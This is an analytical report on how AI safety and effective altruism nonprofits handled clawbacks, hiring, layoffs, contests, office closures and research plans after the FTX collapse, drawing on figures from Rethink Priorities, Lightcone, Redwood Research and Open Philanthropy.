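GiveWell and Lightcone repaid similar shares of their grants, about 42% and 43%. But the estate had also asked the New Venture Fund for half of GiveWell's grant, so the estate may have recovered most of that grant in total. GiveWell had unrestricted funds available, while Lightcone had to borrow against future grants. A charity that had already spent its grant could still settle quickly if it had another way to pay.

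Legal costs also affected the choice. If a charity would spend F dollars on lawyers to keep a grant of G dollars, and has a probability p of losing and repaying it all, fighting costs pG + F on average. That is cheaper than returning the money if p is below 1 − F/G. With fees at 15% of the grant, as in Lightcone's case, fighting is cheaper unless the charity has more than an 85% chance of losing. But Lightcone settled, and a full trial would have cost more. A group with a $50,000 grant and $25,000 in legal fees would need at least an even chance of winning. The formula leaves out the managers' time and any duty to FTX's customers.

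Small recipients had some protection because the estate's lawyers were expensive. A commenter on Robinson's announcement put their rates at $750 to $2,000 an hour, so a $50,000 grant would have paid for between 25 and 67 hours. A court-appointed examiner reported in May 2024 that FTX had made over 1,200 charitable donations. Its lawyers had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing, and had decided that the smallest donations were not worth pursuing. But *FTX Examiner Report*, the forum post that quotes these findings, adds that many people with grants under $50,000 had received clawback letters. A small grantee could reasonably expect to avoid a lawsuit, but in late 2022 it could not know which grants the lawyers would consider too small to pursue.

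Some recipients that resisted returning the money may have done better. In July 2025, FTX agreed to drop six lawsuits over $28.75 million in political donations, according to Law360. But those defendants were political groups rather than charities, and they may have paid something in exchange.

The duty to FTX's customers was strongest for groups with unspent money, because they could give it up without taking anything from their other donors. A group that had spent its grant had to ask someone else to pay for returning it. ARC acknowledged that the moral question was harder for these organizations, especially if they had spent the money on projects they would never have started without FTX. One of Habryka's critics thought it strange that he had written so much about the harm FTX had caused but had not returned its money. Habryka answered that he probably would have if Lightcone had been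 able to.

Customers recovered much more than most people expected in 2022. In October 2024, a court approved a plan to repay them in full (Fortune, 2024). Repayments were based on the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the bankruptcy, when crypto prices were low, so many customers still missed the later rise. The proposed plan for a separate settlement, described in The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million*, values customers' lost crypto at more recent prices and subtracts what they get from the bankruptcy.

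The $70 million from nonprofits was only about 0.4% of the $16 billion that FTX reportedly held in deposits. Repayments that could ruin a charity therefore made little difference to the average customer. The duty to repay remains, since any small debtor could make the same argument, but spending heavily on lawyers to recover small grants is harder to justify.

### Should the law protect charities?

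Habryka thinks bankruptcy law is "kind of broken" in its treatment of nonprofits. He pointed out that several judges had ruled against charities, found the results unfair and called for a change in the law. The case for protecting charities is that they can't audit their donors. If a charity promptly spends a grant on the agreed work, a later clawback harms people who had nothing to do with the fraud, either donors whose money goes toward the repayment or people who lose the charity's programs. The threat of a clawback alone can also keep innocent groups from using their money for years.

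Habryka suggested extending the 1998 exception to donations from companies and foundations. Current law protects a charity more when its donor is a rich individual than when the donor gave through a company, although the charity may be unable to see the donor's finances in either case.

A commenter who debated the law with Habryka doubted that this would have helped Lightcone. The exception doesn't apply to actual fraud, and FTX's creditors suffered fraud. Congress would also have to choose a limit that worked for companies as different as grocery chains and technology startups. A limit based on profits would have protected nothing here, because FTX had reported large losses on its taxes.

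The commenter also objected to shortening the look-back period. Lightcone received all its FTX money within about seven months, so only a very short period would protect it. The owner of a failing company could then give its remaining money to favorite charities rather than leave it for creditors. He also argued that the charity had at least achieved something with the donation, while the victims had got nothing from it. He was therefore reluctant to support any reform that left victims without a meaningful recovery, though he was open to giving charities more protection if the donor company had passed a proper audit.

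His argument is strongest for money that a charity still has. A possible compromise would let an innocent charity repay only what it had not spent or committed when the donor went bankrupt. By Habryka's account, Lightcone's $700,000 offer was more than that. But such a rule would have cost ARC nearly its whole grant and Lightcone very little, because ARC had spent its money more slowly. It would also encourage any charity with doubts about a donor to spend the money as fast as possible.

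## Pausing hiring, withdrawing offers and cutting staff

After deciding what to do with its FTX money, a group still had to operate on what was left. Research nonprofits spend most of their money on staff, so managers soon had to consider cutting back on jobs and pay. Their five main options are listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse, although a pay cut is easier to reverse than a withdrawn offer.

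| Option | Can the employer reverse it? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not opening a job | Yes, by advertising it later | Staff who expected help, and people who might have applied |
| Stopping a search | Usually, though the best candidates may have gone elsewhere | Applicants who have spent time on tests and interviews |
| Withdrawing an offer | Rarely | One candidate, who may already have resigned from another job |
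| Cutting pay | Yes, if employees stay long enough | All staff, especially those with few savings |
| Laying people off | Rarely | The people dismissed, and colleagues who take over their work |

Not opening a job is the mildest form of hiring pause, but it can save a lot compared with a pay cut. In a donor appeal, Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that one more AI policy researcher would cost $114,000, of which only $69,000 was salary. The rest would go on taxes, benefits, travel and extra administrative work. Ignoring payroll taxes, an employer would have to cut the pay of more than 16 such researchers by 10% to save the same amount.

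But a group saves that $114,000 only compared with a budget that included the new job. If it has six months of runway at its current spending, it still has six months after deciding not to hire, whereas hiring would leave it with less. To make its existing money last longer, it has to cut something it already pays for, which is why the Center on Long-Term Risk resorted to pay cuts.

### Rethink Priorities' hiring pause

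Rethink Priorities could manage mostly by pausing hiring. Its longtermism department had grown from three people to 19 during 2022, including research assistants, temporary fellows and contractors. Money was the main limit on further growth. In November 2022, its managers estimated about a 7% chance that a shortage of skilled candidates would hold back growth of 25% in 2023, and about a 20% chance that a shortage of management capacity would.

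Rethink Priorities' leaders planned no layoffs, and the hiring pause mainly affected three teams. General Longtermism looked for large new projects that might reduce threats to humanity's survival. Special Projects helped new organizations start and acted as their fiscal sponsor. Surveys studied public opinion and the effective altruism movement. Rethink Priorities had been about to advertise some longtermism research jobs in December 2022 but postponed them until later in 2023. It had not yet advertised the jobs, so no candidate lost an offer or wasted time applying.

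One search, which Special Projects had started before the collapse, went ahead. Wildeford and colleagues explained that the team needed help to evaluate and take on new projects as a fiscal sponsor. There was also a financial argument for hiring, although they didn't make it in their statement. According to Rethink Priorities, the sponsored projects were supposed to raise their own money and pay for the team's work from their budgets. A new employee could therefore help fund their own salary, which a researcher on the General Longtermism team could not easily do.

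The exception looks sensible in hindsight. Rethink Priorities (2023) reported that in the following year Special Projects supported 11 outside organizations and initiatives, up from seven the year before. Those 11 spent $5.1 million. The groups it helped included Apollo Research, which tries to detect and prevent deception by AI systems.

### Did the jobs open, and did anyone lose one?

Rethink Priorities as a whole kept hiring. It expected to hire 14 people in 2023, down from 32 the year before, and to finish the year with 72 permanent staff, up 24%. That was almost exactly the growth rate in the "moderate growth" plan it had shown donors just after FTX collapsed. Its new fundraising goals assumed 12 months of reserves instead of 18, so it had become either less cautious about reserves or less hopeful of filling them.

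Rethink Priorities' staff numbers are consistent with its plan to avoid layoffs. It had 58 permanent staff at the end of 2022, added 14 in 2023 and ended that year with 72. If the 14 counts every new hire, nobody left all year, which would be unusual for an organization of that size. The 14 may instead be a net figure, or the two staff counts may have used slightly different definitions. Rethink Priorities also warned that late staff changes could make the total slightly wrong. The figures therefore don't rule out a few dismissals, but there seems to be no public record of any layoffs or salary cuts there in 2023.

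A reader later noticed that the organization's website no longer listed anyone under AI governance or existential security (formerly General Longtermism). A representative replied that the members of both teams were still doing their work under a new name, and that the Special Projects program was supporting more than 50 people on AI projects.

The postponed longtermism jobs fared worse. In a strategy published in spring 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) tentatively planned a hiring round for its Existential Security team, most likely between July and September, and hoped to expand the team significantly. But it named funding as the main obstacle to hiring and warned that success in raising money was "far from guaranteed".

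There is no sign that the hiring round took place. In a mid-2023 review of its first five years, Rethink Priorities (2023) wrote that the team had "significant unused management capacity" and lacked the money for new hires. The strategy had called for four full-time people from mid-May, plus a researcher with a separate agenda. At the end of the year, the team's leader, Snodin, still counted four full-time members in *Incubating AI x-risk projects*. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential.) He had struggled to get money even for contractors. Some of the postponed jobs may have opened in the AI governance team, in the same department, but the team whose hiring Rethink Priorities had explicitly paused apparently did not grow.

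The team had also considered a cheaper kind of hiring, in which it would pay one or two "founders in residence" for three to 12 months while they looked for a project to start. By December, Snodin was listing this among the ideas the team had not tried. He suspected that some of the most experienced founders stayed away because the team couldn't offer them much financial security.

Managers could nominally reverse the pause, but it lasted at least a year for this team. It left the team with managers who had time to supervise people it couldn't afford to employ. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* (2024) records a later grant of $2.1 million that covered the Existential Security program and five others, but the database entry doesn't list each program's share.

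### AI Impacts: a hire already under way

AI Impacts lost little to FTX and kept hiring. In 2022 it chose five people from more than 250 applicants, and in late December it was still finalizing the hiring of one of them, the research analyst Jeffrey Heninger. He was evidently already working with the group, since Stewart and Grace credited him with a finished analysis of the history of altitude records in manned flight and with ongoing work on why people sometimes decide against developing a technology.

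Stopping at that point would have wasted the search and hurt someone who was already contributing. Hiring another researcher was only an option in the group's more expensive plan. Rethink Priorities similarly continued a search it had already begun and postponed jobs it had not advertised. Neither group described this as a policy, but it is a reasonable one, because if a manager has to disappoint someone, it is better to disappoint people who have not yet arranged their lives around the job.

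### Withdrawn offers

There seems to be no public record of an AI safety group withdrawing a job offer because FTX collapsed. This is only weak evidence that none did, because candidates who hope to work in a small field have good reason not to complain about its employers.

The technology industry provides better evidence of how withdrawn offers affect candidates. Several companies, including Twitter and the crypto exchange Coinbase, had withdrawn offers earlier in 2022. Fortune (2022) interviewed Ryan Riahi, a student who had stopped pursuing opportunities at companies including Meta and SpaceX when Coinbase offered him a job as a software engineer. Another graduate lost an offer days before the start date and no longer wanted to work in crypto. An employer that withdraws offers can therefore damage recruitment for its whole industry. This was a particular danger for AI safety groups because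 they were trying to persuade people to leave safer careers. In *Twitter, Coinbase, and Redfin are rescinding job offers*, McGlauflin (2022) called the practice a short-term solution that could have long-term consequences.

Withdrawing an offer does much more harm after the candidate has resigned from their current job, because they may lose their income as well as the opportunity. Someone who has already moved may also owe rent in a city where they have no other reason to live. Candidates from abroad can be worse off still, because a work visa normally depends on a job with the sponsoring employer.

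In Britain, a candidate who accepts an unconditional offer usually has a contract, so an employer who withdraws the offer may owe at least pay for the notice period. Most American jobs are "at will", meaning either side can end them at any time, so a candidate whose offer is withdrawn often has little legal claim.

The closest documented parallel to a withdrawn job offer in the FTX case is Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge doctoral student who had to leave when his Future Fund grant never arrived. Howcroft reported that he asked the university to pause his place for the rest of the academic year. He had started a four-year course relying on the promised grant, much as a new employee might leave an old job relying on an offer. But he was a student and the promise came from the funder, so his case doesn't show that any employer withdrew an offer.

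People in his position had some help. Open Philanthropy offered grants for career changes, and High Impact Professionals' *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees* invited people who had lost Future Fund money to join a directory and offered to suggest them for suitable jobs. The service was useful to someone who could wait a few weeks for work, but it could not replace a salary that was due to start on Monday.

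### Keeping part of the promise

An employer that can't afford a permanent hire may still be able to offer a shorter contract or compensation. Rethink Priorities estimated that a researcher with a $69,000 salary costs $114,000 a year in total. If the employer spends $100,000 a month, a six-month contract for that researcher would cost about $57,000, or 17 days of its spending. Three months' salary as compensation would cost $17,250, or about five days.

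The contract has an advantage over the payment because the group gets six months of work and may find a new funder in that time. The candidate gets an income and can apply for other jobs while employed. An employee who has moved from another country may also have time to find another employer willing to sponsor a visa.

There are good arguments against honoring an offer. The money would shorten the runway for existing staff, some of whom may also have moved countries for their jobs. A group with four months of money left might also have to dismiss the new hire soon after they start. If the candidate hasn't resigned from their current job, the kindest thing may be to withdraw the offer at once, or to say how much runway is left and let them decide. Once they have resigned, the case for a contract or payment is much stronger, because the employer's promise caused their loss. That would use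 only five days of runway, and a group that couldn't spare that much probably shouldn't have made the offer.

### Layoffs at Redwood Research

Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021 to do technical research on AI safety, is the clearest case of an AI safety group that both lost a Future Fund grant and laid people off. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published in March 2023, anonymous critics wrote that the fund had awarded Redwood $6.6 million but never paid the money. They also described "several rounds of substantial layoffs and other attrition", with around 10 departures in all. The research team had shrunk from a peak of 15 to 10, counting people on work trials in both figures.

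Redwood's critics did not link its layoffs to the loss of expected FTX money. They blamed changes of research direction, each of which had led to several people losing their jobs, and thought that more senior researchers could have spared Redwood some of the disruption. Redwood's leaders considered growing too fast their most important mistake, and expected a smaller staff to get better management.

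The missing $6.6 million grant may still have mattered, since it was nearly half as large as the roughly $14 million Redwood had received for its own operations, excluding the shared office it ran. With that money coming, Redwood might have given people more time to find a place in the new research program. But the critics gave no dates for the layoffs and did not separate them from voluntary departures, so it is impossible to tell how many people lost their jobs after November 2022, let alone because of FTX.

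The critics wrote anonymously because they feared for their careers, and they told readers not to assume they were unbiased. Their account of the departures is more reliable than their anonymity and possible bias might suggest, because Redwood saw a draft before publication and its leaders publicly disputed other parts of the critique without denying the layoffs.

### FTX or the wider fall in funding?

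A fall in technology shares also reduced the money available. The Nasdaq Composite index lost about a third of its value in 2022, and Open Philanthropy's assets shrank too because much of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. AI safety groups would have faced a more selective funder even if FTX had not collapsed.

The timing suggests that FTX's collapse triggered the hiring pause at Rethink Priorities. Most of the fall in share prices had already happened by early November, and the organization was still preparing to advertise longtermism jobs the next month. It changed course within weeks of the bankruptcy, and its leaders named FTX as the reason.

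The length of the pause is harder to explain. Rethink Priorities admitted a year later that it had underestimated how far other funders would cut back at the same time. Snodin had allowed for the changes since mid-2022 and still found funders slower, more selective and more skeptical of his team's work than he had expected. Some of that skepticism was about incubation (starting new projects) and would have been a problem in a better year for funding too.

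The two causes also reinforced each other, because Open Philanthropy had less to give just as FTX's former grantees began to apply to it. One reader of *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* urged Open Philanthropy to raise its longtermist spending "quite significantly" for about a year. That might have let more groups avoid a hiring pause, but Open Philanthropy would have had to spend faster from a much smaller fortune, with no assurance that another large donor would appear by the year's end.

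A hiring pause should last longer when funding is short generally than when a single donor has failed. If only FTX had failed, Rethink Priorities could reasonably have expected to find other donors and reopen the longtermism jobs within a year. But its other funders were also pulling back, so expecting to reopen them "later in 2023" was too optimistic, and anyone waiting for one of those jobs would have done better to look elsewhere.

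## Cancelling, shrinking or rescuing programs

Contests, fellowships and shared offices that already depended on FTX money still needed funding even if an organization paused hiring. These programs were awkward to stop because people outside the organization had arranged their time around them. For each one, a manager had to work out what the group already owed participants, how much money stopping would save, whether another funder would pay, and whether the program could restart later.

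The saving is usually well below the program's budget:

net saving = planned spending still to come − unavoidable bills − compensation to participants

Suppose a group has budgeted $40,000 for a retreat and has paid a $10,000 deposit it can't recover. It owes the venue another $10,000 even if it cancels, and 30 participants have each spent $200 on plane tickets. If the group cancels and reimburses them, it saves $14,000. If it had cancelled a month earlier, before it owed the second venue payment and before anyone had bought a ticket, it would have saved $30,000.

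### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually get better at a task as developers make them bigger. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks at which bigger models do worse. Researchers, mostly at New York University, ran it for the Fund for Alignment Research, a nonprofit now called FAR AI. One winning entry told models to redefine π as 462 and then asked for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and answer 3. In their launch post, the organizers called such failures a likely sign that training was producing behavior people don't want.

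The contest opened on 27 June 2022 with a pool of up to $250,000, made up of a grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. In a call for entries that August, the Inverse Scaling Prize team credited the Future Fund with providing the money. The final deadline was 27 October, 15 days before FTX went bankrupt.

By then the entrants had already done the work, and cancelling would have saved only the prize money and some judging. AI Impacts had likewise finished its survey when the grant for it failed to arrive. The contest's second-round terms ruled out claims for damages against FTX Philanthropy, so the winners had to rely on the organizers to find another funder. On 12 December the organizers announced that the Future Fund was no longer providing the pool, and on 21 March 2023 they named Open Philanthropy as its replacement.

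The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds, according to *Inverse Scaling*, the organizers' paper on the results (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). The judges awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, and no second or grand prizes. At $5,000 each, the prizes came to $55,000, or 22% of the original pool.

The first round of the Inverse Scaling Prize suggests that the judges did not become stricter when the money disappeared. They decided that round before the October deadline, when the Future Fund was still expected to pay. They could have given up to two second prizes, but the announcement for that round lists four third prizes and nothing higher. McKenzie and colleagues explained that many of the tasks showed inverse scaling but did not sufficiently demonstrate that it would matter in the real world. However, the organizers may have judged the second round without knowing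 who would pay for it.

Open Philanthropy granted FAR AI $49,500 for the contest, 90% of the $55,000 in prizes. The organizers didn't publish how much they paid out. Their rules let people at FAR AI, New York University, Anthropic and the Future Fund win but not receive cash, so a single winner from one of those places would have reduced the bill to $50,000. The paper thanks Open Philanthropy for funding the prize and FAR AI's staff for distributing the money, so the winners eligible for cash were apparently paid.

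The grant covered nearly all the money the contest turned out to need, but it was only a fifth of what the Future Fund had offered. One grand prize would have added $100,000 and tripled the cost of the rescue. Organizers who lose their funder after a deadline can judge the entries first and then ask a new funder for an exact sum, but they risk announcing a winner they can't pay.

Open Philanthropy spent less than $50,000 to rescue the prizes for a useful set of tests. Other researchers tried the 11 winning tasks on much larger models and found that performance started to improve again on seven, which showed that a consistent decline in smaller models may not continue in larger ones.

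### Contests that were still open

The Future Fund had also been running the AI Worldview Prize, a contest that offered up to $1.5 million to people who challenged the fund's assumptions about the future of AI. *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced* came from an entrant who had already spent a couple of weeks on research and planned to spend five more. A quick answer was valuable to someone at that stage, even if it was no, because they could still avoid most of the work.

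Open Philanthropy decided to run a similar contest in early 2023 so that the entrants' effort would not go to waste. It stressed that this was a new contest, with a smaller prize pool, different judges and different criteria for winning. It told people who had finished research but not yet posted it that work posted after 23 September 2022 was eligible. Entrants could therefore reuse their Future Fund entries, but they had no claim to the prizes the fund had advertised.

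Open Philanthropy eventually awarded $225,000 to six entries. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament on existential risk and described this as an award outside the contest.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had a contest at an earlier stage, *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*. Benchmarks are standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. The center promised at least $100,000 in total, and up to $500,000 if the entries were good enough. The Future Fund's regranting program supported the contest, and the deadline was not until August 2023.

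That contest was cancelled. A reader who found its website down asked whether it was still open, and a commenter replied that it wasn't. Oliver Z, who worked at the center, then confirmed that a competition had lost its funding "due to the FTX Collapse". He didn't name the competition, but his comment fits the question about the benchmark prizes.

Cancelling saved at least the guaranteed $100,000. The deadline was nine months away, so many entrants had probably done little work, though some may have submitted ideas early. It is unclear whether the center offered them anything.

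The center returned to the idea in March 2024 with a $250,000 contest funded by Schmidt Sciences. The Center for AI Safety's *USD250K in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement* set a deadline of 25 February 2025, 18 months after the old one. The new contest asked for benchmarks that tested AI safety empirically, whereas the cancelled one had accepted a short written proposal, so someone with an idea from 2022 might have had to build the test before entering. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported that SafeBench received nearly 100 submissions and awarded the full $250,000 to eight winners.

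The center was also funding Autocast, a competition to build AI systems that forecast events, with $625,000 in advertised prizes. On 31 December 2022 a participant, hrosspet (2022), asked in *Source of funding* whether any of the money came from FTX. The organizers didn't answer directly, but replied on 10 January that they were waiting for a funding decision from Open Philanthropy and that the center would cover the first $125,000 round if Open Philanthropy could not. Their reply is consistent with a lost FTX grant but doesn't prove there was one.

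The same participant complained in *Competition deadline changed?* (hrosspet, 2022) that the first round's deadline had moved from February to June 2023 without notice to entrants. In their January reply about funding, the organizers had also said that Open Philanthropy might want to make the competition part of NeurIPS 2023, a major machine learning conference. The Autocast contest page gives a different end date, 17 April 2023, and lists no winners.

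| Contest | Prizes first offered | Outcome | Prizes awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize | Up to $250,000 | Completed with a new funder | 11 prizes, nominally worth $55,000 |
| AI Worldview Prize | Up to $1.5 million | Replaced by a new contest | $225,000 in the new contest |
| Benchmark ideas | $100,000 to $500,000 | Cancelled, with a separate contest later | $250,000 in the later contest |
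| Autocast | $625,000 | Delayed | Unclear |

The sums first offered were mostly maximums, so the table overstates how much entrants lost. The Inverse Scaling Prize would probably have paid only about $55,000 even if FTX had survived. It was also the easiest of the four to rescue, because its entrants had finished their work and it needed little money.

A contest organizer can avoid most of this trouble by having the whole prize pool in the bank before inviting entries. This would have helped less with FTX money, because the FTX estate could have demanded it back even after the organizer had paid the winners.

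Outside AI safety, the MIT Media Lab (2022) announced on 16 November, five days after the bankruptcy, that it had cancelled its planned Future Fellowship for 2023/2024. The fellowship would have covered students' tuition and living costs, plus $25,000 a year for research. Applicants still had months to make other plans, far longer than Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge doctoral student, had.

### The Lightcone Offices

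Lightcone's shared workspace in Berkeley was a much bigger commitment than any of these contests. It opened in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related subjects, and about 500 to 600 people used it. Three organizations, including FAR AI and AI Impacts, had their main office there.

*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* put the offices' costs at $70,000 a month for rent, about $35,000 for food and drink and about $5,000 for contractors. That is about $110,000 a month, or $1.32 million a year. Lightcone's staff time cost roughly $75,000 a year more.

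On 26 January 2023, Lightcone told users that the offices would close after 24 March. Oliver Habryka said the offices were valuable only if the surrounding community of AI safety researchers and effective altruists was "roughly on track" to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted for some time that it was, and the FTX collapse greatly increased his doubts. He now thought there was a substantial chance that helping the community grow was harmful.

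One reason was his worry that much of what people called safety research was hard to distinguish from work that made AI more powerful. He also worried that talk about the dangers of AI had encouraged companies to race. He thought the offices had strengthened a social hierarchy he disliked, and he regretted giving in to pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward.

His colleague Ben Pace had more practical objections. He thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week at the offices to run them well, and ideally about half, but the team was also working on its hotel. The offices were hard to experiment with because users expected a stable place to work. He had seen few new collaborations there except between people who already knew each other well. He had also come to distrust his own admissions policy, which gave heavy weight to a person's standing in the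 community, including major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX.

Lightcone also had financial reasons to close the offices. It had used FTX grants for them, and it ran out of money around the time of the announcement. Habryka said he could no longer justify spending money, effort and energy on the community.

Even so, the evidence doesn't support calling the closure an FTX budget cut. Habryka had written down many of his doubts in October 2022, before the collapse. Lightcone also abandoned its plan to move the offices into the hotel it was renovating, even though the move would have eliminated the $70,000 rent. Habryka's doubts weren't a convenient excuse for a shortage of money either, since many of Lightcone's potential donors belonged to the community he was criticizing.

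The timing doesn't show whether FTX's collapse caused Lightcone to close its offices. Habryka had doubts in October but did not announce the closure until January, and in between the collapse damaged both his trust in the community and Lightcone's finances. He also suggested that some of his doubts came from feeling alienated as the community became more professional. We can say only that the collapse contributed to the decision and that Lightcone gave mainly nonfinancial reasons for it. Whether it would have kept the offices open with plenty of money is unknown.

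Users got eight weeks' notice. Keeping the offices open for that long cost about $200,000, at $110,000 a month, although Lightcone would have owed some of the rent anyway. Before the announcement, Pace had interviewed the leaders of the three resident organizations and 13 other users about how the closure would affect them. He offered to introduce users to the landlord, WeWork, which rented rooms for $1,000 to $6,000 a month depending on the number of desks. One such room would have added about 1% to 7% to AI Impacts' estimated monthly spending.

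Lightcone estimated that its rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be, because it had chosen a flexible contract it could leave easily instead of a normal lease of one or two years. A normal lease would have cost about $47,000 a month. If the rent was $70,000 a month throughout, Lightcone paid about $1.4 million over 20 months, while a two-year lease would have cost about $1.12 million. The lease would have saved about $280,000 even if the offices had been empty for the last four months. But Lightcone couldn't have known this in 2021, when it was still finding out whether anybody wanted the offices. The flexible contract also let it open within three weeks.

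The hotel later became Lighthaven, a conference center that mostly hosts programs and charges for them. Lightcone's old offices were free, and more than 100 people had more or less permanent access to them. Lighthaven has perhaps 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's staff. When a reader asked why Lightcone was again providing a building for the community it had doubted, a Lightcone representative answered that charging users made relationships less "sycophantic" and that Lightcone was now more selective about whom it supported.

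### The Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship offered talented high school students scholarships and a summer program in California to help them into high-impact careers, so its scope was broader than AI safety. By July 2022 it had received $5 million each from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* entry. The Future Fund figure comes from the fund's own grant list, so it may include money that never arrived.

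Atlas continued operating after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy gave it $2 million in general support in 2023, on top of an earlier $1.8 million. General support helps a program in this position because its managers can spend the money on whatever has lost funding.

In November 2023, Atlas announced that it was closing because funding had changed, its programs had achieved less than its staff expected, and some staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety. The change in funding may refer partly to FTX, but the other two reasons could have led Atlas to close even if the Future Fund had still been operating. Open Philanthropy's money gave Atlas more time to judge its results before deciding than a program that closed in November 2022 would have had.

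### MATS and its different funder

MATS (Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars) trains new AI safety researchers through seminars and a period of independent research with a mentor. Open Philanthropy gave about $3.59 million for the program's third cohort through two other nonprofits, with $2,047,268 going through BERI and $1,538,000 through AI Safety Support.

Neither grant description mentions FTX. MATS may also have had Future Fund money, so it can't serve as an example of a program with no exposure to the collapse. But it had a large commitment from a surviving funder that had already supported its previous cohort, so it did not have to start its search for money from nothing. The contest organizers, by contrast, had to find a replacement funder after their entrants had finished, and the Center for AI Safety cancelled its benchmark prizes.

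The organizations that hosted MATS, and others around it, were less secure than MATS. BERI had received its own FTX money, which it later returned. But the MATS grant was only for that program, so BERI could not simply use it to settle with the FTX estate.

MATS participants also worked at the Lightcone Offices, many of them for about two and a half months. Lightcone tried to choose a closing date that wouldn't disrupt their mentorships, so the cohort could finish, but MATS would need desks elsewhere for later cohorts. A program's budget can omit this dependence because free office space isn't an expense until someone has to replace it.

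## Changing research plans that had assumed abundant funding

If a research team studies what a rich funder should build and the funder loses its money, nobody can act on the results, so the team loses the reason for its work. This can happen even when the team has a year's salaries in the bank, and cutting costs doesn't solve it.

The General Longtermism team at Rethink Priorities had made research plans that assumed abundant funding. Its leader, Linch Zhang, described the team's first year in a review that Rethink Priorities published at the end of 2022. The team had averaged the equivalent of about five full-time staff and had spent about $721,000 from January to November, mostly on pay. It had enough money from sources other than FTX to last until the end of 2023. This gave it 13 months of runway, more than twice what CLR had after cutting its budget.

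### Research for very rich funders

The team's main goal was to help create "longtermist megaprojects", which might reduce existential risk while spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This goal made sense only if donors were going to give much more, since a single project spending $200 million a year would have cost more than the $160 million the Future Fund had reportedly awarded by September 2022.

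The researchers began by collecting a few hundred ideas from existing lists, experts and one another. They removed duplicates, vague ideas and ideas that couldn't grow very large, which left just over 100. They then scored each idea on its impact at scale, its cost, the chance of making progress, the risk of doing harm and the team's suitability for the work. Ideas that scored well, or that divided the scorers, could get a "speedrun", a study of 10 to 15 hours by a junior researcher. The best would go on to longer research and a search for founders.

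The assumption of plentiful money therefore affected the list before anyone scored it. An idea that could do a lot of good with $300,000 but could never use more might have been cut in the first round. Ideas like that became much more useful after FTX collapsed.

The team also had influence through Zhang's grantmaking. He had been a Future Fund regrantor, recommending 16 grants to 10 people and groups, and a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. He now expected to do less of this work in 2023.

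### A fourfold fall

Zhang estimated that the total funds available to effective altruism had "roughly halved twice" since the start of 2022. He blamed the fall in technology shares and the collapse of FTX. He had not evaluated the estimate rigorously, and elsewhere in the review he called a similar one a light impression that he had not checked with large funders.

He seems to have been roughly right, based on public data. *Questioning the new “EA is funding constrained” narrative* cites 2022 data that put Open Philanthropy's endowment at $22.5 billion and the combined wealth of FTX's founders at $16.5 billion. Losing the founders' money would have reduced the $39 billion total by 42%. If Open Philanthropy's assets also fell by half, slightly more than the drop it reported for 2022, the total fell by a factor of about 3.5.

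*Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (Sempere, 2022) put the peak at close to $50 billion, including $24 billion for Bankman-Fried, so FTX again accounted for almost half. Moskovitz's surviving fortune was hard to measure. He said Bloomberg's estimate was fairly close, apart from about $3 billion in foundation assets. The Forbes estimate was about half of Bloomberg's, so anyone using it would have thought the fall was much worse.

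The starting figure was also too high when Zhang chose the team's strategy in early 2022, because Bankman-Fried's fortune depended on companies that couldn't repay their customers. Some of the apparent fall was therefore a correction to that estimate.

When donors' wealth falls, their annual giving doesn't fall by the same proportion. Open Philanthropy's money was meant to last for decades, and in January 2023 Karnofsky expected its longtermist giving to stay flat or rise in the coming years, despite the higher bar. The fourfold estimate is therefore a better guide to what donors could afford in the long run than to the next year's grants.

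Megaprojects depended on that long-run money. When Open Philanthropy set its new bar for grants, it assumed that longtermist work would get 30% to 50% of its available funding. If it had about $11 billion left, the longtermist share was $3.4 billion to $5.6 billion. A project that spent $200 million a year for ten years would have used 36% to 59% of that share.

When funding falls, projects must do more good per dollar to be worth funding. Suppose, as a simple model, that each doubling of total funding buys the same amount of additional good. The value of the last dollar is then inversely proportional to the total, so if funding falls to a quarter of its previous level, the last dollar does four times as much good. The minimum a project must meet also rises fourfold, so a project that did twice as much good per dollar as the old minimum would do only half as much as the new one requires.

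Large projects are also at a disadvantage because their later spending usually achieves less per dollar than their earlier spending. For this reason, Open Philanthropy sometimes ranked parts of the same grant separately, and the first $1 million could rank much higher than the next. A funder using that method might fund a pilot but not the megaproject. Zhang similarly concluded that if the team kept working on new projects, it should look for smaller, highly cost-effective ones.

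The team would have had difficulty finding the money elsewhere. *Questioning the new “EA is funding constrained” narrative* points out that the usual funding totals exclude donors such as the Gates Foundation, which had $67.3 billion in 2022. But more than half of the foundation's spending that year went to global health and development, so its wealth was little help to someone planning a project on existential risk. A government could also have afforded a megaproject, but the team would have needed different research to persuade one.

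### The work that stopped

The team had planned to do 20 speedruns before reviewing its approach and had finished 13 when FTX collapsed. Rethink Priorities' *Scalable longtermist projects*, the introduction to the published studies, puts the original plan at more than 20 and says the researchers paused "to reassess as a result of the FTX collapse".

The pause saved hardly any money. Seven more studies would have taken one person 70 to 105 hours, or less than three weeks. At the team's average cost of about $13,200 per person per month, that time would have cost roughly $6,000 to $9,000. The team could easily have afforded the studies, but it no longer knew whether anyone would use the results.

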